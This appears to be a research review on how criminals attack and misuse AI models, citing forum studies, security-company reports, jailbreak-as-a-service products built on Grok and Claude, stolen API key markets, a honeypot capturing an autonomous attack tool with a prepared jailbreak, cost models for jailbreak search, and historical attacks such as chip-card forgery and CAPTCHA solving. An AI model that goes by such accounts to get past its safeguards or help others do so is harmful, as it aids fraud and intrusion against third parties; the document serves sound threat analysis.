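To test the argument, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, leaving out attacks done entirely by hand. Researchers had carried out several of the eight. In the clearest criminal case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's facial recognition system and obtained $77 million. The fraud needed AI-generated faces, but the account doesn't mention any optimised search for the model's weaknesses. Raff and colleagues say that fingerprints or in-person registration would have made the fraud much harder.

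Even so, they consider evasion by attackers without full knowledge of the model a realistic threat. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models to other companies. Antivirus programs are another exception, because an attacker can buy a copy and take it apart. They expect optimised attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their other defences.

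### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Practitioners seem to agree that the threat isn't urgent, judging by several studies from 2020 to 2022 that Apruzzese and colleagues summarise. In a survey of 28 companies by Kumar and colleagues, most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning. When Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, the general reaction was "Why do so?" Reports of such attacks were also scarce. In August 2022, a search of more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database found only two for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

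However, these surveys mostly measure awareness and concern, which may be low because people have never looked for attacks. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. If practitioners can't say whether they would notice an attack, the fact that they haven't noticed one is weak evidence that none occurred.

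A lack of reports is better evidence against widespread use than against occasional use. If thousands of phishers were using optimised pages, some victims would report them and investigators would probably find the tools. But a few skilled attackers who each used a method sparingly could escape notice for years. Companies may also not disclose the attacks they find.

Raff and colleagues suggest that companies check a random sample of their models' decisions to put an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks. A company that examined 1,000 delivered emails and found no attacks could be 95 per cent confident that attacks made up less than about 0.3 per cent of delivered emails. The five travel companies receive about 50 million emails a month after filtering, so the same result would still allow for up to 150,000 attacks a month, about 300 times the number reported by their staff.

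## What criminals buy, sell and discuss

An email or web page that got past a detector seldom shows how its maker learned to evade it. Criminals' conversations may reveal more, because people who sell tools or ask for help have to describe what they are doing. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied these conversations to find out how far criminals had adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

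### The Cambridge forum study

The material came from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 relevant threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two researchers categorised 3,203 of these by hand, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

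A language model picked out 2,603 of the 3,203 threads, and the rest came from random samples. The model tended to pick long discussions about programming with AI. Hughes and colleagues say the threads it picked would have given a "wholly misleading" picture on their own, because the random samples showed that other uses were far more common.

Generative AI had spread mainly in businesses that were already automated and earned little per item. Forum members used it to run social media bots, fill websites with text that would attract search traffic and advertising money, and talk to the victims of romance scams. Some of these schemes made only a few hundred dollars a week. The researchers found almost no discussion of AI changing ransomware or the management of hijacked computers.

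Several of these businesses have to evade search engines and social networks, which try to detect fake accounts and mass-produced text. The members' advice on avoiding detection resembles manual probing. One member used ChatGPT only to expand paragraphs they had written themselves, and reported no penalty so far. Another recommended testing on a few disposable accounts first. Programs produced and posted the content, but people found out by trial and error what the platforms would allow.

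The researchers found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompts on these forums, and the only mentions they found of successful attacks on companies' chatbots were news stories. If criminals use automated search against deployed models, they don't discuss it there.

### Jailbreaks that last a week

Forum members were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. They mostly asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, and hardly anyone described getting useful results. People who claimed to have developed one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found that 212 jailbreak services relied on only eight underlying systems.

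Interest in these products has fallen since early 2024, and members have turned to jailbreaking mainstream models themselves. This worked well at first, but since late 2024 they have complained that jailbreaks are hard to find and usually stop working within a week.

Jailbreaks that stop working quickly are expensive to keep replacing. If each one lasts a week, an attacker needs 52 a year. Random search on Grok 4.5 cost FAR.AI an average of $58 per jailbreak, and at that price a year's supply would cost about $3,000. If each jailbreak instead took seven hours of an expert's time, valued at $970, a year's supply would cost about $50,000. Few individual scammers would pay that, but a business could divide the cost among its customers. With subscriptions at $12.99 a month, 20 customers would cover the $3,000 and 324 would cover the $50,000, not counting the fees for using the model.

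Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work by adding cost and delay, even though people can get around them. Some members had switched to older models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update the model. But these models were slower and less capable. The researchers also point to a seller who charged $1 each for fake nude images of real women. This business suggests that customers couldn't easily get the images from mainstream models. The researchers propose tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work.

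The argument is persuasive for openly harmful requests. It applies less to the ordinary programming help that members mostly wanted, since getting help to fix a website's code doesn't require a jailbreak.

Low-skilled users seem to have gained the least. To get working code from a chatbot, they had to know what to ask for and recognise mistakes in the answer. They could also already buy or download ready-made scripts. Experienced programmers saved some time. The study therefore offers little evidence that jailbroken chatbots turn beginners into capable hackers.

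The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. By then, many members were using Claude for routine programming, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers attribute to better safeguards.

### Services built on other companies' models

Security companies that follow the criminal market describe a busier trade. The table shows four services that they reported between July and October 2026.

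| Service | Advertised price | Underlying model | How it gets past safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | Grok | a jailbreak of unknown origin |
| AI Pentest Checker | free for the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 | jailbreaks probably devised by hand |
| Luciferus | $35 to $75 a month on a forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | possibly Qwen | a model without safeguards |
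| MONST3R-AI | not reported | models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | not explained |

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* traces Kriminal to SpaceXAI's Grok. The website's code names the provider, and the chatbot said it was Grok 4 when researchers asked. ThreatDown treats this answer as only suggestive, because operators can make a service report whatever they like. Kriminal pays for Grok's answers and resells them. Its site is on the open web and Google indexes it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

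Neither clue shows whether Kriminal's operators found their jailbreak by hand, copied it from a forum or ran a search. The business would look the same to customers in each case.

Kriminal may not be a large service. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* gives the operators' figures of more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, but even if they are true, the average user has sent only about eight messages.

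The origin of AI Pentest Checker is clearer. Penetration testing, or pentesting, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which is legal with the owner's permission. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a forum member called Trim. On 31 March, Trim posted a tutorial on six ways to get past Claude's safeguards. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a product that combined jailbroken Claude with 14 conventional scanning tools.

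Trim's methods were conversational ploys a person would think of, so this looks like hand probing followed by reuse. The tutorial also recommended other models to use when Claude refused, an example of the outside option. Trim later claimed to have used a leaked copy of Claude Fable 5's hidden instructions. Cato points out that an attacker who knows such instructions can work around each rule instead of probing blindly. Inside information can therefore replace some of the queries a search would need.

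Trim claimed that one method worked in 90 per cent of attempts. FAR.AI tested 1,500 candidates on Claude Opus 4.8, the version in Trim's product, and found no universal jailbreak among them. Both results could be correct, because FAR.AI prepared its candidates in advance, while Trim could respond to a refusal. Trim's tool also had an easier task, because assessing flaws in a website is normal work for security testers and some requests may not have needed a jailbreak.

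### Models without safeguards

Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, a service that a seller advertised on a criminal forum in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify the claim and thinks, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba lets anyone download.

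Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it supplied code. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it works.

Subscribers to a service like this pay to avoid installing a model or finding a new jailbreak every week, and the original developer can't ban them. The price is typical of the market. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), drawing on the Russian security company Positive Technologies, gives a usual range of $20 to $50 a month and reports that sellers pass off ordinary language models as specialised hacking tools.

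More skilled criminals seem to be making the same switch without a middleman. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that mentions of downloadable models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on them. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some members removed the safeguards themselves.

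Jailbreaking was still the most popular AI topic on these forums, and discussion of it grew by about three-quarters. This is consistent with the Cambridge study, because people may talk about jailbreaks more when they have to keep looking for new ones.

### How stolen accounts change the calculation

Criminals can also use a commercial model at someone else's expense by stealing an API key, a kind of password that identifies a customer's programs to the model. The provider charges each query to the key's owner. Security researchers call this theft of access "LLMjacking", and the security company Sysdig dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

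Thieves often find keys that companies have left exposed. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine. Pillar described a supply chain in which different groups find access, check it and sell it.

LLMjacking has left some companies with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), as reported in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and one victim that was charged nearly $1 million.

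A customer who used $2,000 worth of queries through that reseller would get a 97 per cent discount. This matches the largest discount that Google's researchers found on the dark web for access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the developer bans an account.

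The discount lowers the price an attacker pays for every query, while the guarantee lowers the price of a flagged one. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptive search, for example, took 660,000 queries and cost $330 in fees. If we again assume that the provider flags 1 per cent of the queries and closes an account after every ten flags, the attacker loses 660 accounts. The break-even volumes in the table assume that copying the method costs $22,240 and that an expert could find each jailbreak by hand for $970.

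| Type of access | Query fees | Lost accounts | Total | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts at $1 each | $330 | $660 | $990 | never |
| Stolen keys at $4 each, fees paid by the victim | $0 | $2,640 | $2,640 | never |
| 97% discount, replacement accounts at $1 | $10 | $660 | $670 | 75 jailbreaks |
| 97% discount, free replacements | $10 | $0 | $10 | 24 jailbreaks |

Trim reported paying a reseller $4 for a Claude key, which is the price in the second row. At that price, stolen keys are good value for someone who keeps each one for a month, but not for a search that loses hundreds of them. The free replacements save about twice as much as the discount, and would save about 20 times as much if the provider flagged 10 per cent of the queries.

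Probably no seller would replace 660 accounts for a customer who had paid $10. Even if each replacement took only ten minutes, the attacker would spend 110 hours waiting. The guarantee is more realistic for someone who loses an account now and then, such as an attacker who probes by hand or uses an existing jailbreak. Stolen accounts may therefore help simple attackers at least as much as those who automate.

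A hijacked company account would suit automated search better, because companies often have high usage limits. In one of Google's cases, thieves made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours. At that rate, the institute's 660,000 queries would take less than 11 hours, compared with 275 days at 2,400 queries a day. Hultquist says a company that has just adopted AI may think a sudden rise in use is normal. But a stolen key doesn't switch off the model's safeguards, and the provider can still flag the queries. In the cases that Muncaster and Sugue describe, the thieves resold the access or used it for their own operations. Neither mentions thieves using it to search for jailbreaks.

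### Automated attacks with prepared jailbreaks

Criminals automate their use of stolen access. The buyer of MONST3R-AI supplies stolen keys and a list of targets, and an AI agent looks for weaknesses in those targets. Pogorelec writes that this sidesteps the provider's safety training but doesn't explain how. With stolen keys, someone else is billed for the requests, but the model may still refuse them. The tool might include a jailbreak, or its requests might look enough like legitimate security testing that the model accepts them.

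Symantec obtained more direct evidence with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, which included a ready-made jailbreak. The model was to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining programs, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

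The operators thought they were instructing a working model, so they had no reason to exaggerate as a seller might. Their tool automated the search for victims and for models to use, but it sent each model the same prepared jailbreak. The captured text doesn't show whether a person wrote the jailbreak, copied it or developed it with a search program.

The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from outside, most of them attempts to find usable models, try stolen keys or check for exposed configuration files. For these attackers, trying another system probably took less effort than searching for a better jailbreak.

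### What the developers report

Model developers can see conversations that never appear on a forum. According to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, Anthropic's latest quarterly misuse report identified people in more than 20 countries who had tried to use Claude for malicious purposes. The number of countries shows that attempts are widespread, but not how many succeeded or what methods people used.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving "beyond basic prompting" to systems of several autonomous agents. Hughes and colleagues discuss an earlier Anthropic report on spies who used a coding assistant to run common hacking tools on a larger scale, and cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Both the Google and Anthropic reports describe automated attacks on other organisations. They aren't evidence of automated search against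 the model itself, because an attacker can run a hundred agents on a model that one person jailbroke by hand.

To settle the question, developers would need to publish how many queries banned users made before a jailbreak worked, and how similar those queries were. A long run of near-identical requests would suggest that the user ran a search program, while a single successful request that matches a forum post would suggest that the user copied it.

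### Biases in the evidence

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they missed invitation-only groups and people who work in private. They argue that if AI had produced a major advance, guides and tools based on it would have appeared on the open forums by now. This argument is good for most criminal tools but weaker for jailbreaks, because publishing a jailbreak helps the model's developer block it. A group with a good search program would do better to keep it secret and sell access to the jailbroken model.

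Counts of forum posts can also mislead, because criminals who stop posting may have moved somewhere less visible. In Bitsight's data, discussion of AI grew by 45 per cent while mentions of ransomware fell by 49 per cent. Bitsight thinks police action and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall.

Security companies sell protection, so they benefit when a threat sounds serious. ThreatDown's page on Kriminal carries the warning "You have six months to prepare." *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote for a security company, refers to the "robust weaponization" of AI in 2025. Findings from these companies that make the threat sound less serious deserve extra weight, because they run against the companies' commercial interest. ThreatDown reported that Kriminal was mostly Grok, though it could have presented it as a dangerous new model. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service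 in 2026* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, says that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks and haven't embraced autonomous hacking as expected.

Sellers have the strongest reason to exaggerate. MONST3R-AI's seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, a claim Bitsight couldn't check. Prices are also uncertain, because an advertisement shows what a seller asks, not what anyone paid. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in scams, many of them offering access to Claude that the seller didn't have. Some of the largest discounts may therefore be for accounts that don't exist.

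## Techniques that passed from research to crime, and some that did not

Forum posts and advertisements give an incomplete picture of what criminals are doing now. Older techniques are better documented because forensic reports, market prices and court cases show what happened after researchers or legitimate companies developed them. Criminals adopted some of these techniques within about a year. For others, they found a cheaper alternative or never had much use for the technique.

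### Crime as a start-up without investors

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs who face most of the problems of a new technology company. Their account has six stages, illustrated here with the parcel scam:

1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. People have to order goods online and expect messages about deliveries.
2. **Barriers to entry** keep some criminals out, such as the skill to build a convincing payment page.
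3. **Pathways to scale** let a crime grow beyond its first experiments. The scammer might rent a service that sends millions of messages.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow this growth. For the scammer, it could be a shortage of people to move the stolen money.
5. **Weak defenders** give the crime room to grow, because nobody is responsible for stopping it or because those who try can't.
6. **Saturation** sets the final limit, for example when so many scammers send parcel messages that people stop believing them.

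The researchers explain on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for development out of its profits. They compare this to running a technology start-up with the finances of an ice-cream stall. A gang that could set aside $500 a week would need 80 weeks to buy the $40,000 search program in the earlier invented example, even if the program would eventually pay for itself many times over.

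Hughes and colleagues write that new kinds of attack rarely come from the criminal underground, which lacks the money, skills and organisation for research. Most come from universities, security companies and governments, which helps explain why criminals borrow so much. Criminals are better at turning an existing technique into a business. Published research can therefore spare them some of the fixed cost of developing an attack, though usually not the cost of making a demonstration reliable enough to use every day.

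The six stages are broad enough to describe almost any crime in hindsight, so a case that fits them is weak evidence for them. They are more useful for finding where a technique stalled.

### A chip-card attack that criminals copied

Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues showed in *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010) that a thief could pay in shops with a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. The special parts cost $199: a $189 circuit board, an $8 card reader and a $2 chip. The attack also used a laptop and required only elementary programming and engineering skills.

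Some critics thought the equipment was too bulky for real crime, or that customers would cancel their cards before a thief could use them. Others called the attack theoretical, although the researchers had carried it out on live terminals at three sites. Murdoch and colleagues replied that shrinking the equipment was mostly a mechanical problem. Criminal gangs already built miniature card-copying devices that did more complicated things. Drimer also warned, according to Silicon UK's *Chip And PIN Is ‘Broken’, Researchers Claim*, that one criminal could develop a kit that others could use without understanding it.

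The forecast came true about a year later, in May 2011, when a French banking group noticed that a dozen chip cards stolen in France were being used in Belgium. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) reports that investigators examined one of the cards and found everything needed for the attack built into it. The card looked ordinary and was only slightly thicker than a genuine one. The forensic analysis took three months of full-time work.

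The gang made about 7,000 transactions with 40 modified cards, according to slides by Ferradi, and the net loss was just under €600,000. That is about €86 per transaction and €15,000 per card. Nobody has reported what the cards cost to develop. If the work took an engineer six months, it would have cost about $145,000 at $139 an hour, the rate used earlier for hired security experts. SecurityWeek's *Fraudsters Stole $680,000 Via MitM Attack on EMV Cards* gives the total loss as $680,000, or $17,000 per card. At that rate, the gang would have recovered the development cost with nine cards, or about 17 if it resold the goods at half price.

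It isn't certain that the engineer learned the attack from the paper. The timing fits and the cards exploited the same flaw, but other researchers had noticed the underlying weakness in 1999. Murdoch and colleagues were also hearing regularly from bank customers who had lost money soon after a theft, even though the thief couldn't have known the PIN. They thought their attack might explain some of these cases, so a few criminals may have discovered it before they did.

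The industry's slow response gave the gang time to profit. British banks had less incentive to look for flaws because they could hold the customer responsible when a payment record showed a correct PIN. A complete fix required banks, card companies and terminal makers to cooperate, and reissuing the cards would take years. Nearly three months after the researchers notified the industry, there was still no fix.

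SecurityWeek reports that extra checks in the payment network and a newer method of authenticating cards eventually ended the attack. Murdoch and colleagues had said in 2010 that this authentication method wouldn't help by itself, so the network checks were probably a large part of the reason the attack ended.

The crime was also hard to scale, because each forgery needed parts from two stolen cards and a person to use it in a shop. Help Net Security's *Criminals hacked chip-and-PIN system by perfecting researchers’ PoC attack* reports that police caught the gang because its members kept returning to the same few places. Investigators compared the times and places of the purchases with records of nearby mobile phones, which led them to a 25-year-old woman and then to the rest of the gang, including the engineer. Drimer had feared a kit, which would have spread the development cost over more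 gangs, but no source here reports that anyone sold one.

Allodi and colleagues contrast chip-card criminals, who they say update their methods quickly, with the work-averse attackers on the web. They cite Murdoch and colleagues for the claim about chip-card criminals, but that paper mainly describes an attack by researchers, so the contrast may be weaker than it sounds.

Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, because many of those involved benefit from making ordinary events sound impressive. In this smart card fraud, the X-ray images support the description. But investigators called it the most sophisticated smart card fraud they knew of, which suggests that such cases are rare.

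### CAPTCHAs and the price of human labour

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as typing a distorted word or sorting a set of pictures, that websites use to keep out programs. Attackers can write software to solve these tests or pay people to solve them. Both options have had market prices for many years, and those prices are the best historical evidence on when automation is worth its fixed cost.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found that human labour had largely outcompeted software at solving CAPTCHAs. A 2006 advertisement implied a price of about $10 per thousand solved puzzles. By 2010, customers could pay as little as $1 per thousand, and a service could hire workers for 50 cents per thousand.

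They worked out how much use a software solver would need to compete with those workers. Suppose that it costs $10,000 to develop and nothing to run. The break-even volume is then

$10,000 ÷ $0.0005 = 20 million solved puzzles

A solver that is right 30 per cent of the time would need more than 65 million attempts to reach that number. The same calculation applies to hand probing and automated search, but here human labour costs so little that even a large business may never reach the break-even volume.

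Software for solving CAPTCHAs rarely worked long enough to be worth developing. In December 2009, a blog reported a program that could solve puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a widely used service. By 24 January 2010, reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and nobody updated the program. The developers of Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums, included their own solvers at first, but forum software kept changing in response, and in August 2009 they added connections to human solving services. The owner of one such service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

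The researchers explain that CAPTCHAs reverse the usual contest between attacker and defender. Spammers can easily write new messages, which are harder for a filter to recognise, whereas a website can easily produce a new kind of CAPTCHA that the attacker then has to recognise. A defender who can change the problem cheaply can make an attacker's fixed cost recur every few weeks.

Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers. A software solver with 30 per cent accuracy would get only two or three puzzles right, on average, before reaching that limit. People, who were right 75 to 90 per cent of the time, would average between 15 and 63 correct answers per address. A sudden fall in the success rate across a site could also reveal that somebody was using software.

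### What changed after 2010

Better image recognition weakened the case for paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. *Robot Visions* (2026) cites a 2016 program that solved Google's picture puzzles 70.78 per cent of the time. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) compared a later program with five human solving services, giving each service 500 puzzles. The program cost almost nothing to run and was more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest service. It was more accurate than two of the services and slightly less accurate than the other three.

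People still solve CAPTCHAs for money, though. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) examined five solving services. Four advertised that people did all the work, and one that AI did. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that human services still charge between $1 and $4 per thousand puzzles. *C-Frame* (2024) recorded 425,257 attacks on CAPTCHAs at 1,417 websites over 92 days. If each attack involved one puzzle, paying people to solve them all would have cost between about $425 and $1,700, which would hardly justify developing a program to do it.

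With a general-purpose AI model, the attacker doesn't have to develop anything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models on 18 kinds of puzzle. They estimated that the best one, GPT-5, could solve the easier kinds for less than 10 cents per success, but that harder kinds would cost 10 to 100 times as much. When they redesigned one easy puzzle to require precise positions and counting, the success rate fell from over 95 per cent to zero.

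Wang and colleagues say that solving the easier puzzles with the model costs about as much as human labour, which they put at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. But 10 cents per puzzle is $100 per thousand, at least 25 times the $1 to $4 that human services charge. Even at 1 cent each, or $10 per thousand, the model would cost more than these services. Neither option has much fixed cost, so the model has no clear price advantage at any volume. It may be more useful to someone whose AI agent is already browsing the web and occasionally encounters a puzzle.

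Specialised services are cheaper. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial solvers, with prices from 10 cents to $5 per thousand solves. The solvers got past every puzzle-based defence tested. Services like these combine people and software, and research the paper cites finds that AI solvers now rival human workers.

They did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, succeeding only 23 per cent of the time on average. It gives each visitor a risk score based on their browser and behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. Defenders had responded to cheap solving by making attackers supply a low-risk browser and behaviour rather than a correct answer. Ousat and colleagues detected one of four common defences on 35,786 popular websites, and 67 per cent of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3.

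Researchers had already used adaptive search against the risk score. One team spent months training a program on live responses and evaded the system up to 99.6 per cent of the time. But Ousat and colleagues found that, on their test sites, a browser with an established account could pass without any training, so an attacker who can get such an account has little reason to run the search. The researchers measured no extra cost per attempt once they had the account. However, acquiring one isn't free, and a large campaign might damage the account's reputation.

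### Testing malware without alerting the defender

Each time malware authors test their work, they may help the defender, as scammers may when they test messages against a spam filter. Legitimate services such as VirusTotal check a file against dozens of antivirus products, but they also share it with the companies that make those products. If a criminal tests new malware there, the companies may learn to detect it before the criminal uses it.

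Scan4You, which ran from about 2009 to 2016, sold the same kind of test without sharing the files. In its 2018 account of the case, the US Department of Justice said the service let customers upload files anonymously and promised not to pass them to antivirus companies. Such services run antivirus products on their own computers and withhold the results from the products' makers. The customer learns which products would catch the file, then changes it and tries again.

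This removes the price of a flagged query from the cost formula. The security company Trend Micro, which helped with the investigation, reported a price of about 15 cents per scan. At that price, an author could test 100 versions of a file for about $15, even if every product flagged the first 99. Thousands of customers shared the fixed cost of buying and maintaining the antivirus products.

One customer used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a US retailer. The theft cost the retailer about $292 million, according to the Department of Justice, so the price of testing was trivial by comparison.

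The service could be detected because it also checked whether security companies had blocked particular web addresses, and these checks reached Trend Micro's own systems. The company's researchers noticed queries from computers in Latvia about addresses that criminals were about to use. Defenders can see queries sent to their servers, whereas an attacker can test a copy of a product privately on their own computer.

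In 2018, a US court sentenced Ruslans Bondars, one of the operators, to 14 years in prison. His partner, Jurijs Martisevs, had pleaded guilty earlier that year. Other services replaced theirs. In May 2025, US and Dutch authorities announced that they had seized AVCheck, which Dutch police described as one of the largest services of this kind. American investigators had made undercover purchases and linked email addresses connected with the services to known ransomware groups.

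These cases are the clearest evidence that criminals will pay for repeated queries when a failed attempt does them no harm. They don't show whether the customers then changed their files by hand or with a program.

The business model also depends on having a copy of the defence. Attackers can buy an antivirus program, but a chatbot or an email provider's filter normally runs only on the company's computers, so they can practise privately only on a substitute.

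### Copying a model through its answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the answers of two older OpenAI models to recover each model's final layer, for less than $20 in query fees. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

The final layer is a small part of a model and can't answer questions by itself. A company that wants a competing product needs the model's abilities, and it can get some of them through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Distillation takes far more queries than the 2024 attack but much less ingenuity, and most of the queries can look like ordinary use.

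In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting data from Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. If each replacement account cost $1, replacing all 24,000 would cost $24,000, or about 0.15 cents per exchange, so bans would add very little to the cost of the data.

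MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also described resellers that ran large networks of accounts and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't see the logs to check them.

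Governments have since joined the dispute. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

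Distillation is not itself a crime, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing products. Using false accounts may raise separate legal questions.

The accused are also companies with investors, engineers and large computing budgets, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what a criminal gang on a small budget would do. It does show that an organisation with enough money and a use for millions of answers will automate its queries. Still, the reported campaigns relied more on volume and a supply of accounts than on a clever search.

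### Processor side channels

Some famous attacks have hardly any recorded criminal use. In January 2018, researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that read secrets from a computer's memory by measuring side effects of how its processor works (a "side channel"). The flaws they exploit affected most computers then in use, and working code soon became public.

By the six-stage account, the preconditions were excellent and the barriers to entry were falling, but the technique seems to have stalled at the next stage because there was no profitable way to scale it. The attacker usually had to get code running on the victim's computer first, and someone who could do that often had easier ways to steal passwords. Spectre could in principle work from a web page, but slowly. In 2021, Google demonstrated a version in its Chrome browser that read about one kilobyte per second, which would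 take about 185 days to read 16 gigabytes of memory. An attacker who knew where to look would need far less time, but would have to find the right location for each target.

Defenders were also unusually well prepared, because researchers had told the main manufacturers months before the announcement. Companies could therefore start releasing protections almost immediately. Browser makers reduced the accuracy of the clocks available to web pages, which made the measurements harder. Chip-card companies had taken much longer to agree on a fix.

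Criminals may have used these attacks without anyone noticing. The researchers who discovered them said exploitation would probably leave no traces in ordinary logs, and that they didn't know whether it had already happened. As with evasive phishing pages, though, occasional use could have stayed hidden more easily than widespread use.

### Conditions for adoption

The table compares these cases on seven conditions that might encourage attackers to adopt a technique. CAPTCHA solving has two columns because its economics changed so much.

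| Condition | Chip-card forgery, 2011 | CAPTCHA software, 2010 | CAPTCHA services, 2026 | Antivirus testing | Distillation | Processor side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded use | one gang | limited | widespread | widespread | several companies | very little |
| Simple methods exhausted | partly | no | no | partly | no | no |
| High payoff | yes | only in bulk | only in bulk | yes | yes | unclear |
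| Reuse across targets | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Packaging by specialists | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cheap feedback | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Low cost of failure | no | no | yes | yes | yes | probably |
| Slow defenders | yes | no | partly | partly | partly | no |

In all four cases where attackers adopted the technique, they reused it across targets and specialists did at least some packaging. This makes economic sense because both spread the fixed cost over more attacks. Feedback was cheap in every case, including the two where the technique saw little use, so cheap feedback may be necessary but clearly isn't enough. The chip-card gang went ahead even though a failed payment could lead to arrest, which suggests that a high payoff can make up for severe consequences of failure.

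Attackers seem to have adopted a technique when someone made it cheap or convenient enough, as Scan4You did with testing, or when it let them use something valuable, such as stolen cards that would otherwise have been useless in shops. They had not clearly run out of simpler alternatives in any of the cases.

Six columns are too few to establish any of this as a rule, since seven yes-or-no conditions have 128 possible combinations and two of the columns describe the same kind of defence at different times. Many of the entries are also judgements made knowing how each case turned out. The table covers cases that became famous or ended in court, so it leaves out the many research attacks that nobody copied and any that criminals still use in secret. A fairer test would take every attack published in a given year, rate the conditions at the time and check a decade later which attacks criminals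 had adopted.
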